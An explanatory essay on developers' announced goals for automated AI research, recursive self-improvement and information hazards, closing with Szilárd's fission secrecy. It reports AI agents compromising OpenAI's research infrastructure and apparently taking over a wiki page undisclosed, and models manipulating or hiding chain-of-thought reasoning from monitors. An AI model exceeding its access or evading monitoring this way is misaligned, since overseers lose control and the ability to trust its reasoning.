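# Developers' public targets for automated AI researchers, and whether outside warnings still matter

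## What automated AI research is and how a warning about it could do harm

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to build better AI: choosing, designing, coding, running and analysing experiments. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now pursue it openly. In *Research acceleration* (2026), a post of 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern" on schedule and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also admitted that it did not yet know how to complete the process safely. On the same day, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay in which he hoped for voluntary slowdowns across the industry, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026).

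Some people outside the AI companies feared for years that AI would speed up its own development. They deliberately kept quiet because they thought that warning it could happen soon might encourage the race they hoped to prevent. Developers have now announced it as a goal themselves, with target dates. The outsiders' caution, their warnings, or both may therefore no longer serve a purpose. Whether that is so depends on what automated AI research is and how talking about it could do harm.

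### The work, and the loop it might start

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into two broad kinds, engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. OpenAI uses a finer breakdown from the research group Epoch AI, with six stages: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Some of these stages are much more automated than others.

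AI systems are already very good at tasks where someone else has set the goal. Anthropic runs the same test with every model release, giving the model code that trains a small AI system and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while keeping it correct. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speedup. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

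It is less clear how well models choose what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour and showed various models the work up to that point. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the human had proposed the better next step. The best model won 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. That is a real trend, but Anthropic picked moments where the human choice had room for improvement, so the results are not evidence that models have better judgement than researchers in general. At OpenAI, high-level planning is still a minimal fraction of what the agents produce.

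Recursive self-improvement means that each generation of AI systems helps design and build the next. The underlying argument goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credit the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the term and rightly complain that people use it inconsistently. Anthropic reserves it for a system that designs its successor with full autonomy. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, applies it to AI systems that take over meaningful parts of the work. The looser sense is more useful here because AI progress could become self-reinforcing well before humans stop being involved.

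*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems that do research well enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match experts at running costs like today's, a single developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

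Whether such a loop sustains itself or fades depends on how strong its links are. Cunningham and colleagues write $A$ for algorithmic efficiency (the less computing power it takes to train a model to a given level, the higher $A$ is), $\dot{A}$ for the rate at which people and machines improve it, and $C$ for the capabilities of the resulting models. An elasticity, $\varepsilon$, is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a one per cent change in another. Suppose the number of human researchers and the stock of chips stay the same. Progress in algorithms then keeps accelerating if

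$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The term $\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}$ reflects how past discoveries affect the next one. In traditional industries it is well below one, because the easy ideas are found first. The product $\varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is the feedback loop, in which better algorithms produce more capable models, which then find better algorithms. If the two terms sum to less than one, growth gradually dies out. In a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues find that acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point rise on Epoch's index of model capability made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Since coding agents appeared, the figure has been about 9 per cent, which is still too low for the loop to sustain itself, though it has been rising recently.

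Researchers dispute how fast automated AI research could ever run. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson, who studies the question at the nonprofit Forethought, named limited computing power as the strongest objection to a fast pace. Chan and colleagues also cite scarce data, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that last for months.

If the loop did take hold, Chan and colleagues fear that capabilities would outrun society's ability to steer them, that humans would lose oversight of systems they no longer build, and that some state or company would gain a lead too large for the usual checks on power. But they also expect automation to reach AI research before most other work, partly because it would give a company a major competitive edge. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that, if trends hold until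 AI research effort equals human research effort, AI research effort would keep growing at least 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. A warning that cites these figures can give legislators a reason to prepare, but it can also give executives a business case for investing in automated AI research.

### Who counts as an outsider

An outside warning is a public statement about the dangers of automated AI research, made by someone who neither works nor speaks for a frontier developer. A university professor with no company post clearly qualifies, and so does the head of a watchdog group. Quite a few people who speak on the subject are harder to classify.

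In July 2026, staff of several developers published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of the 1,134 signatories at launch withheld their names. A day later, the blogger thezvi reported 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories were not speaking for their employers, but they are insiders because they work for them. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement, which made the staff's position even harder to separate from the companies'.

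Former employees count as outsiders, but confidentiality agreements can still restrict what they say. The Hill reported on a letter from 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, who complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies. A former employee may know nearly as much as an insider but be less free to talk about it than someone who never signed such an agreement.

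Evaluators with access to a company's systems are also hard to classify. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require independent auditors or public bodies to work inside certain AI companies, and they cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a model. Such an evaluator counts as an outsider because they have a different employer, but they draw on inside knowledge, perhaps under conditions about what may become public. The paper by Chan and colleagues is itself hard to classify. Its authors include Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic alongside academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, so a rule that sorts individuals into insiders and outsiders can't classify the paper as a whole.

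The distinction between insiders and outsiders matters for different reasons to different audiences. A competitor looking for useful hints cares what the speaker knows, and in that respect an embedded evaluator is close to an insider. A legislator deciding whom to believe also cares what the speaker stands to gain, and in that respect the evaluator may look much more like an outside professor.

### Hazards in true information

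The term for the outsiders' worry, "information hazard", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or "enable some agent to cause harm". The paper leaves out false information because its dangers are mostly obvious. In an explainer on the concept, the research group Convergence Analysis stresses that something can be an information hazard even if it never causes harm. The group recommends the weaker phrase "potential information hazard" where nobody has a specific reason to expect harm. This distinction is useful because anyone who would hold back a warning has to say how it would cause harm.

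Bostrom sorts hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard lies in specifics. The obvious case in AI is a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. An idea hazard is a general idea that can do harm even without such detail. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues suggest in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that the 2022 Chinchilla paper, on how to divide a computing budget between model size and training data, may have increased the number of groups able to build powerful language models.

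A template hazard arises when information gives others an example to copy. OpenAI has described how its researchers run several agents at once and which jobs they hand over, and a rival could use that description to reorganise its own staff. A signalling hazard arises when a statement reveals something about whoever makes it. When a developer names March 2028 as its target, rivals may infer that it has unpublished results that make the date look reachable.

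An attention hazard is the risk created by drawing attention to ideas or data that are already "known". Real cases tend to mix the types. Wasil and colleagues think the release of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, sped up the spread of similar models partly by revealing algorithmic insights, which is an idea hazard, and partly through publicity, which is an attention hazard. A typical outside warning about automated AI research is more purely an attention hazard. It contains no model weights or recipe, and its author has no laboratory for anyone to imitate, but it can draw attention to the subject.

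### How attention moves effort

In Bostrom's mechanism, an adversary wants to do harm but does not know which of countless methods would be most effective. If defenders concentrate their public discussion on viral attacks, the adversary can infer, without learning any virology, that viruses are more promising than conventional explosives or chemical weapons. This shortens the search, and effort that would have gone into dead ends goes into viruses. The better the defenders identify their own weak points, the more useful their conclusions become to an attacker. Suppressing the discussion is also risky, because an adversary who notices the attempt may conclude that the secret is worth having.

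An AI laboratory could be in the same position as the adversary. It could spend its money, chips and talented staff on larger training runs, better data, new model designs, cheaper operation, robots, business products or automating its own research. It cannot pursue all of these at full strength, and its managers do not know in advance which will succeed, so they look for clues. Sustained alarm about automated research among well-informed people is one such clue, since few people bother to warn against something they expect to fail. The managers would then raise their estimate of what automated research could yield and move chips and staff to it from other projects.

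Each step can fail. The managers may have reached the same estimate long before, dismiss the warning as exaggerated, or be convinced but have no spare chips. In any of these cases, effort doesn't change and the attention does no harm.

This kind of harm doesn't require anyone to have bad intentions. Bostrom calls one such case a competitiveness hazard, in which a competitor grows stronger by learning something and someone else loses out. In his example, a job applicant loses to a rival who knew more, and only the losing applicant is harmed. If automated AI research goes badly, it may also harm people who were never competing. That is closer to what Bostrom calls a development hazard, in which progress in a field creates capabilities with bad consequences, regardless of the competition.

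A warning could do harm by leading rivals to invest more, or to invest sooner. More investment makes the race closer. Wasil and colleagues imagine twenty major laboratories, all within three months of catching the leader. All of them, including the careful ones, feel pressure to cut back on safety work, and as the careful ones do so, the pressure on the rest increases. The perception of a close race adds to this pressure, so talk alone could increase it.

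Timing matters because the safety work is unfinished. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting AI systems to follow human intentions) and monitoring well enough to go on scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described a debate inside OpenAI about the same thing. If Pachocki is right, a warning that brings automated research forward by six months gives the people working on those problems up to six months less. OpenAI's answer is that an automated AI researcher can also do safety research. That would reduce the harm, and might even reverse it, but only if safety work sped up at least as much as everything else, which OpenAI says it cannot assume.

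Even the laboratory that moves first may gain little. Bostrom gives the example of a country that is already far ahead and speeds up its military research. Its secrets might leak faster as its lead grows, leaving it no safer than before while both sides get more destructive weapons sooner.

### The difference one more warning makes

Someone deciding whether to publish a warning cannot unsay what others have said. The right measure is therefore the marginal effect, the difference one more statement makes given everything already said. Write $S$ for all the statements now in public, $w$ for the new warning and $R$ for the level of risk. The marginal effect of the warning on risk is then

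$$R(S \cup \{w\}) - R(S)$$

The effect of one more warning can be close to zero even when the combined effect of public discussion is large. Suppose twenty years of discussion have raised the share of its budget that a laboratory spends on automating research from 5 per cent to 30. A professor who then writes another article is responsible only for the difference between 30 per cent and whatever the share becomes after the article appears. The new share might be 30.01 per cent, exactly 30 if the managers have made up their minds, or a little under 30 if the article persuades one of them to hold back. The effect need not be zero, and Bostrom thought that further discussion of a public idea could still add to the risk.

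Small contributions can add up. If a thousand people each dismiss their own contribution as negligible, the combined effect may not be. A research community settling on a common policy should therefore ask what difference the whole policy makes, while an individual whose silence would change nobody else's behaviour should ask only what difference the one article makes. Wasil and colleagues also point out that publication is irreversible, whereas a person who holds something back can release it later. This favours waiting when the size of the risk is very uncertain, though less so for warnings than for model weights or technical findings, because a warning is useless after the event.

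The good a warning might do, like the harm, depends on how much it adds to what its audience already knows, and this differs between audiences. OpenAI's competitors presumably read its announcements closely. It is much less clear that legislators and voters read them, or believe them when they do. So another outside warning could add almost nothing to the hazard and still be worth publishing, while a warning with technical detail that only specialists can use might add to the hazard and inform hardly anyone else.

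## What developers have announced, and what they mean by it

How much another outside warning adds depends on what developers have already said. Their statements fall into four kinds. A target is something a developer intends to achieve, usually by a given date. A forecast is what the speaker expects to happen, no matter who does it. A progress report describes what has already happened, and a warning describes what could go wrong.

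A target only states an intention, so a developer can miss it without having said anything false. A forecast can be wrong, but a single outcome can't show whether a forecast of 60 per cent was right. Anyone with enough access can check a progress report straight away. Warnings are the hardest to check, because people who heed them may prevent the thing they were warned about.

OpenAI has announced target dates for automating AI research. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the dates "plausible" and added that the company had set goals before and "missed them miserably". The day after the announcement, The Information, a technology news site, called the dates a "very specific prediction". A company can sensibly spend billions on a goal it thinks it has a one-in-three chance of meeting, so anyone who treats the goal as a prediction may greatly overestimate the company's confidence.

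### OpenAI's two dates

OpenAI (2025) announced both targets in a livestream on 28 October, the same day it presented its new corporate structure. Pachocki said that by September 2026 the company wanted "quite capable AI research interns" that would use a lot of computing power to speed up its researchers' work. By March 2028 it wanted a "meaningful, fully automated AI researcher" that could deliver larger research projects autonomously. He also warned that OpenAI might be quite wrong about the dates.

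Pachocki measured progress by how long a person would need for the tasks a model can do. In October 2025 that was about five hours. He expected the figure to rise rapidly, partly because algorithms would improve and partly because models could use far more computing power on each problem. For problems as important as scientific breakthroughs, he thought using entire data centres would be reasonable. In a written summary, Altman mentioned running the systems on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the specialised chips used for modern AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

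Altman gave two reasons for announcing the plan publicly. One was that its possible effects were so large that the public had an interest in knowing about it. He gave the other when an audience member asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. He said the term had become overloaded, and that naming a goal and a date was more useful than looking for a definition that would satisfy everyone. That is a fair point, since outsiders can hold the company to a dated goal.

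OpenAI also had an unstated commercial reason to set out an ambitious research plan. In the same livestream, Altman put the company's infrastructure commitments at about $1.4 trillion and said it would need much more if Pachocki's research worked out and customers wanted the results. Investors and suppliers are more likely to accept such sums if they believe automated research is a few years away. The public-interest reason may still be sincere, but OpenAI would have had grounds to publish the dates without it.

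When someone asked how far OpenAI's internal models were ahead of its public ones, Pachocki answered that the company had not been withholding "something extremely crazy". Altman said that OpenAI had many of the necessary pieces and could predict fairly well what they would do together. That answer may have been more useful to competitors than the dates, because it suggested that OpenAI was relying on components that already worked rather than on a secret breakthrough.

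### What counts as an automated AI researcher

OpenAI has kept the March 2028 date but changed its description of what should exist by then. In a spring 2026 podcast interview, transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Pachocki distinguished the intern from the researcher by how long the system can work on its own and how precisely someone has to specify the task. An intern could try out a particular idea for improving a model, or run an evaluation differently. Pachocki did not expect any system that year to act on an instruction as broad as "Go solve alignment".

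He made a similar distinction in an interview with MIT Technology Review, which The Decoder summarised in March 2026. He said he used to spend a week coding experiments that AI now completed over a weekend, but he would not yet let it "take the reins and design the whole thing".

In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that AI systems working alongside OpenAI's staff might be doing "a significant fraction" of its research by March 2028. They added that "entirely automating everything" was not the future they wanted. By September, OpenAI was describing its goal as an automated AI researcher that could work under human supervision.

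Some of this may be a change of emphasis, since the company could choose to supervise a system that is able to work without people. But "a significant fraction" is a weaker goal than "fully automated", and it could mean a fifth of the research or four fifths. None of these descriptions includes a test for whether OpenAI has reached the goal, so in March 2028 the company could declare success with any of several quite different systems. Kahn explained the 2028 researcher as a system that could set its own research questions, which is a reasonable reading, but OpenAI's September post contains no such requirement.

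### OpenAI's progress report of September 2026

OpenAI has at least defined its "intern": a system that can handle "well-defined research tasks" under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A human intern who could do only this would still need someone else to come up with the idea and decide what to do with the result. OpenAI concluded from its own measurements that it had such a system. The October 2025 target also required the intern to speed up researchers' work. As evidence of this, OpenAI offered usage figures, success rates and the impressions of its staff.

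By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of one AI agent running. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked.

The figure measures running time, not results. An agent that spends the night on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total as one that spends it fixing a serious bug. A researcher who keeps four agents busy all day accounts for four agent-workdays, even if most of their work is discarded. Kahn opened his article by saying that the agents produced "more than three days of research output" for each human day. That is a much stronger claim than OpenAI's, which Kahn quoted later in the article.

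OpenAI also published what its researchers' use of agents would cost an outside customer. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million respectively. At the start of the year, the median researcher had used agents only modestly. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build its infrastructure. Such heavy use suggests that they find the agents helpful, although they presumably don't pay for them themselves.

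Better evidence comes from how often the agents succeed. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge sessions from January to July, leaving out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty, which OpenAI measured by how long a human would need. But a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI's definition of an intern extends to tasks of a few days. Agents probably need more help with those, since OpenAI found that more complex tasks needed more steering.

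People at OpenAI seem to have been taking routine problems to the agents. Several teams had held office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main internal technical support channels, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had picked up the traffic.

OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a small share of its agents' output, measured in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Counting tokens may understate the agents' planning, because a decision to abandon a project fits in one sentence, while the project's code may run to thousands of lines. However, OpenAI separately reported that people still set its research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

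OpenAI did not expect overall progress to rise as fast as these figures. As agents take over the easier work, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of researchers' time and limit overall progress. Computing power is another limit. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's stock of computing power had also grown a lot since 2025, so the increase can't all be due to the agents. OpenAI called its measurements preliminary.

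It also disclosed the effects of restricting its own research. On 20 July it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service used for training and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 7 August it found preliminary evidence that one of them, GPT-6 Astra, might have critical hacking capabilities, and confined the model to more secure environments. In the following week the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent. Researchers shifted most of it to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the drop. A limit on one model may therefore do little to slow a laboratory as a whole.

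OpenAI called for a requirement that it and other companies publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. It promised to keep reporting even without such a requirement, while protecting security and proprietary information. A recent incident had shown the weakness of leaving disclosure to the company. Days before the post, according to Kahn, evidence emerged that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had failed to disclose it. OpenAI did publish a second report on 18 November, with sections on the cost of agents relative to human labour and on how researchers divide their time.

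### Pachocki's essay of the same day

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) gave a blunter reason for pursuing recursive self-improvement than OpenAI's institutional post had. He wrote that OpenAI focuses its research on recursive self-improvement because the company believes it is "the only way to remain at the frontier". He added that greatly accelerating AI research, especially in the short term, was not necessarily the right thing for the research community to do collectively.

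The two positions are compatible, because each company may conclude that it has to automate its research as long as the others do, even if all of them would prefer a slower pace. Pachocki proposed steering the process so that people remain part of it, and coordinating to slow down where necessary. He hoped companies would slow down voluntarily until the industry had shared safety standards, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could then enforce.

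Kahn found the essay's argument circular, because its strongest case for training smarter models quickly was the need to defend against dangerous AI. It would be circular if the only danger came from the developer building the defence, but Pachocki also had other people's systems in mind, including agents that criminals might train to do harm. A developer that stopped would still face those. The harder problem is that every developer can make the same argument, and each new defensive model gives other developers another reason to continue.

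Pachocki also wrote in the essay that internal results gave him a "strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He did not describe the results, so competitors learned only that OpenAI's chief scientist had seen something encouraging.

He was more specific about priorities, saying that OpenAI believed it could make its models better at mathematics research by concentrating on it, but had chosen not to because automating AI research and alignment research seemed more urgent. This is direct evidence of a laboratory moving effort from one line of work to another, and a rival could learn more from it than from a general statement of ambition.

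The essay's warning was also quite technical. OpenAI had relied heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works on a problem, but Pachocki reported that the company could rely on it less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI often has to supervise those messages during training, which creates an incentive for models to make their reasoning look good. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing any of it down. An outsider could have guessed some of this, but only an insider could report that OpenAI's own evaluations supported it.

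### Anthropic's figures without a target

*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, traces how the company's work has changed since 2021. Its timeline ends with AI agents that build and train their own successors, dated "20XX?". Anthropic thinks such agents could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for but may not come at all.

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before the company released its coding agent in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given figures of 90 per cent or more, but those included scripts and experimental code.

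In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines without regard to their quality. Agents also make it practical to write code that nobody would have bothered with before, such as small exploratory tools. When the company polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median respondent estimated getting about four times as much done with its best model as without AI. Anthropic suspected this estimate was also too high, because other research had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

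One experiment tested whether AI agents could carry out a research project themselves. The project asked whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Success was measured by how much of the gap was closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, which cost about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

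Anthropic considers the models weakest at choosing what to work on. In its test of next steps, the best model usually beat the human choice, but only at moments when the researcher had gone off course. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The models are apparently useful for catching mistakes, but a researcher who is already doing well would usually make a worse choice by following their suggestions.

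Anthropic thinks the acceleration can continue despite this weakness. It argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while ideas that change the field arrive years apart. If people supply the direction and agents do the rest, each researcher can steer much more work. The company expects this outcome on current evidence and thinks progress is unlikely to stall. It is least sure about full recursive self-improvement, in which rare faults in today's models could compound as models build their successors.

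### Jack Clark's forecast

A month before Anthropic's article, Clark (2026), one of the company's co-founders, published a forecast in *Automating AI Research*, an issue of his newsletter. He gave a chance of 60 per cent or more that AI research and development would need no human involvement by the end of 2028, and 30 per cent for 2027. By this he meant a system that could plausibly build its own successor autonomously. The forecast covers the whole industry and does not commit Anthropic to building such a system or to any date.

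The event Clark described is also more demanding than OpenAI's target in its later wording. If AI systems could do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028 but still could not produce a successor without people, OpenAI would have met its target, while Clark's forecast would not yet have come true.

Clark relied mainly on public evidence. The best score on SWE-Bench, which uses real software problems, rose from about 2 per cent in late 2023 to 93.9 per cent. On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research from its code and data, it rose from about 21.5 per cent to 95.5 per cent in fifteen months. Agents still trailed human researchers on a test of fine-tuning small models to do better on benchmarks. The best agents scored 25 to 28 per cent, against 51 per cent for the versions made by human researchers.

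Clark gave 2027 a lower chance because he thought AI research needed some creativity, which AI systems had not yet shown in a transformative way as of May 2026. If nobody had automated AI research by the end of 2028, he would conclude that the current approach had some fundamental deficiency. OpenAI's target has no comparable condition under which the company would change its mind.

Part of Clark's case, however, was that companies had made automated AI research their goal. He cited OpenAI's intern target and argued that so much money would surely produce at least some progress. His forecast therefore rests partly on OpenAI's target, so the two are not independent evidence.

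Clark also warned that small alignment errors could build up as AI systems make their own successors. If an alignment technique is 99.9 per cent accurate and its errors compound with each generation, its accuracy falls to about 95 per cent after 50 generations and about 60 per cent after 500. This calculation assumes that nobody corrects the errors. Accuracy would fall less if each generation could repair the previous one's errors, and more if a misaligned system deliberately made its successors worse.

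Axios' *Behind the Curtain* covered the forecast alongside a new research agenda from the Anthropic Institute, which Clark heads. The agenda raised the possibility of an intelligence explosion and the question of how companies and governments might rehearse for one. Axios called this a "positioning play" by a company that had built its brand on being responsible. Clark's motives could have affected which benchmark scores he chose and how he weighed them, but not the scores themselves, which anyone can look up.

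### Google DeepMind and the rest of the field

In May 2026 Clark described Google DeepMind as the most cautious of the three leading developers. He quoted its position that "automation of alignment research should be done when feasible". That position sets no date and covers only alignment research.

By November the company was speaking more freely about recursive self-improvement. On the 19th, *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay for the company's DeepMind Institute, listed it as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence. The others were larger models with more data, new technological paradigms and better coordination between agents. Ten days later the Financial Times published an interview in which the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited recursive self-improvement with much of the company's recent progress. The company had released four Gemini 4 models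 between 13 October and 18 November.

Kavukcuoglu was using the term loosely. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI systems help the company's researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find faults. In the article, Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the loop runs on its own, and he said that people would keep oversight of it. In Anthropic's terms, this would be AI speeding up AI development, not yet recursive self-improvement. A reader who missed this difference might think that Google DeepMind had achieved something that Anthropic was still only warning about.

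Kavukcuoglu described progress but gave no measurements. His remarks were still informative to competitors, because he linked the approach to the laboratory's stronger competitive position, as Faridi (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*. OpenAI had presented automation as necessary for staying at the frontier, and the head of a rival was now saying that it had helped his company catch up.

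Developers can also automate research without announcing any large goal. Clark mentions that Meta has used language models to write optimised kernels, the low-level code that determines how efficiently chips run a model, for its own infrastructure. Other researchers have tried to build better kernels with models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Such work makes AI development cheaper whether or not anyone calls it recursive self-improvement. Some start-ups, by contrast, work only on automating research. One, Recursive Superintelligence, had just raised $500 million when Clark was writing.

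### What the statements leave out

Between them, these companies have said that they want AI to do AI research, and that agents already do much of the coding and a growing share of the experimental work. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. The companies have said much less about how they do this work. OpenAI reported how long its agents ran and what kinds of work they did, but not how it trained them or which of their ideas ended up in its models. Anthropic was more open about its agents' safety research on supervising stronger models.

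The statements also lack a reliable figure for the overall speedup: how much faster a laboratory makes progress with AI than the same people would with the same chips and no AI. The published figures for code and running time cannot supply it, because of a rule known in computing as Amdahl's law, which Anthropic itself cites. If a share $p$ of the original work becomes $s$ times faster and the rest stays the same, then

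$$\text{overall speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose coding used to take half of a research team's time and agents make it eight times faster. The whole job then goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the job would only go twice as fast. Anthropic has already run into this problem, as its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it.

Even this calculation assumes that the work stays the same, but researchers with agents take on projects they would once have skipped. It also leaves out the growth in computing power, which would have sped up research anyway. To separate the effect of agents from that of computing power, a company would have to compare similar teams with and without agents, or estimate what it would have achieved without them. Anthropic asked its staff in a poll to estimate this for their own output, and didn't fully trust the answers.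 A rival deciding how many chips to move into automated research and a legislator deciding how soon to act would both want to know the overall speedup, but neither can work it out from lines of code or hours of running time.

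## Whether earlier warnings sped up the work they warned about

The outsiders who kept quiet about automated AI research were relying on a theory about how people react to warnings, and past warnings can help test it. A past warning did harm as an attention hazard if it led someone to put more effort into an idea than they otherwise would have. That is hard to establish, because nobody can know what would have happened in 1939 without a particular letter or newspaper article. But the physicists who worked on nuclear fission and the founders of today's AI companies left letters, emails and recollections that show what some of them knew and why they acted.

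### Szilárd's attempts at secrecy

In 1933 Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from the Nazis to England, began looking for a way to release the energy in atomic nuclei. He realised that if a neutron could make a nucleus give off two more neutrons, those could strike two further nuclei, and so on, in an enormously powerful chain reaction. He patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. The patent neither hid the idea nor interested the military in it, and according to *New report* (2015), from MIRI, the AI safety institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, it is unclear which of the two Szilárd wanted.

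In 1935 Szilárd proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. The leading British physicists responded coolly, according to the historian Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976). They found secrecy alien to science and thought the chain reaction unworkable, which it was by the mechanisms Szilárd then had in mind. By December 1938 he had given up on the chain reaction too and had written to the Admiralty to withdraw his patent on it, according to his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*. His discretion probably made little difference in those years, since even the people he told weren't interested.

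Weeks later Szilárd learned that scientists in Germany had split the uranium nucleus. If each split released more than one neutron, a chain reaction might be possible after all. Szilárd, by then in New York, wanted to keep this from the Germans. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, responded with "Nuts!" Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 per cent and thought it more cautious to play down the possibility than to assume it would happen, as Szilárd wanted to do.

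In March 1939, Fermi's and Szilárd's experiments both showed that splitting uranium releases neutrons, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publication. Then a French team under Frédéric Joliot-Curie published the same finding. Fermi concluded that there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilárd disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per split, which would determine whether a chain reaction could sustain itself. He and his friends persuaded prominent British physicists to support an agreement not to publish, but the French refused to join.

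The French refused to keep their results secret, partly on principle and partly because they feared losing credit and funding to others. They had also read an American news release that wrongly suggested the main discovery was already public. At Columbia, the head of the physics department decided to publish after hearing that a physicist in Illinois knew of the results, but Szilárd had told that physicist himself and sworn him to secrecy. Both groups decided against secrecy partly because they overestimated how much had already leaked.

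On 22 April 1939 the French published their estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Weart found that this second paper convinced many physicists that chain reactions were a real possibility and led to official research programmes in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union. So Fermi had been wrong to think that there was nothing left to keep secret after the first paper.

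The French paper was a data hazard rather than a warning, but it prompted German scientists to write to their government. One of them, Paul Harteck, told the military that the first country to use the new explosive would have "an unsurpassable advantage over others". Plokhy, who quotes the letter in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, writes that a group of scholars met within a week of the French paper to coordinate research, but that the project had little government support at first and the army drafted many of the physicists. In September, as war broke out, the army took over the project and released physicists from military service to work on it.

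Germany would surely have done some of this work anyway, since fission was discovered there. Secrecy might still have delayed it, because only the Paris and Columbia groups were then doing this kind of experiment.

Szilárd had more success the following year, when Columbia withheld a measurement by Fermi and a colleague. They had found that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong, turned to heavy water and never had enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the American result might have changed the course of the war. Plokhy says instead that the Germans chose heavy water because the physicist Werner Heisenberg had no access to pure graphite, the form of carbon he would have needed. If Plokhy is right, the American result alone would have helped Heisenberg less.

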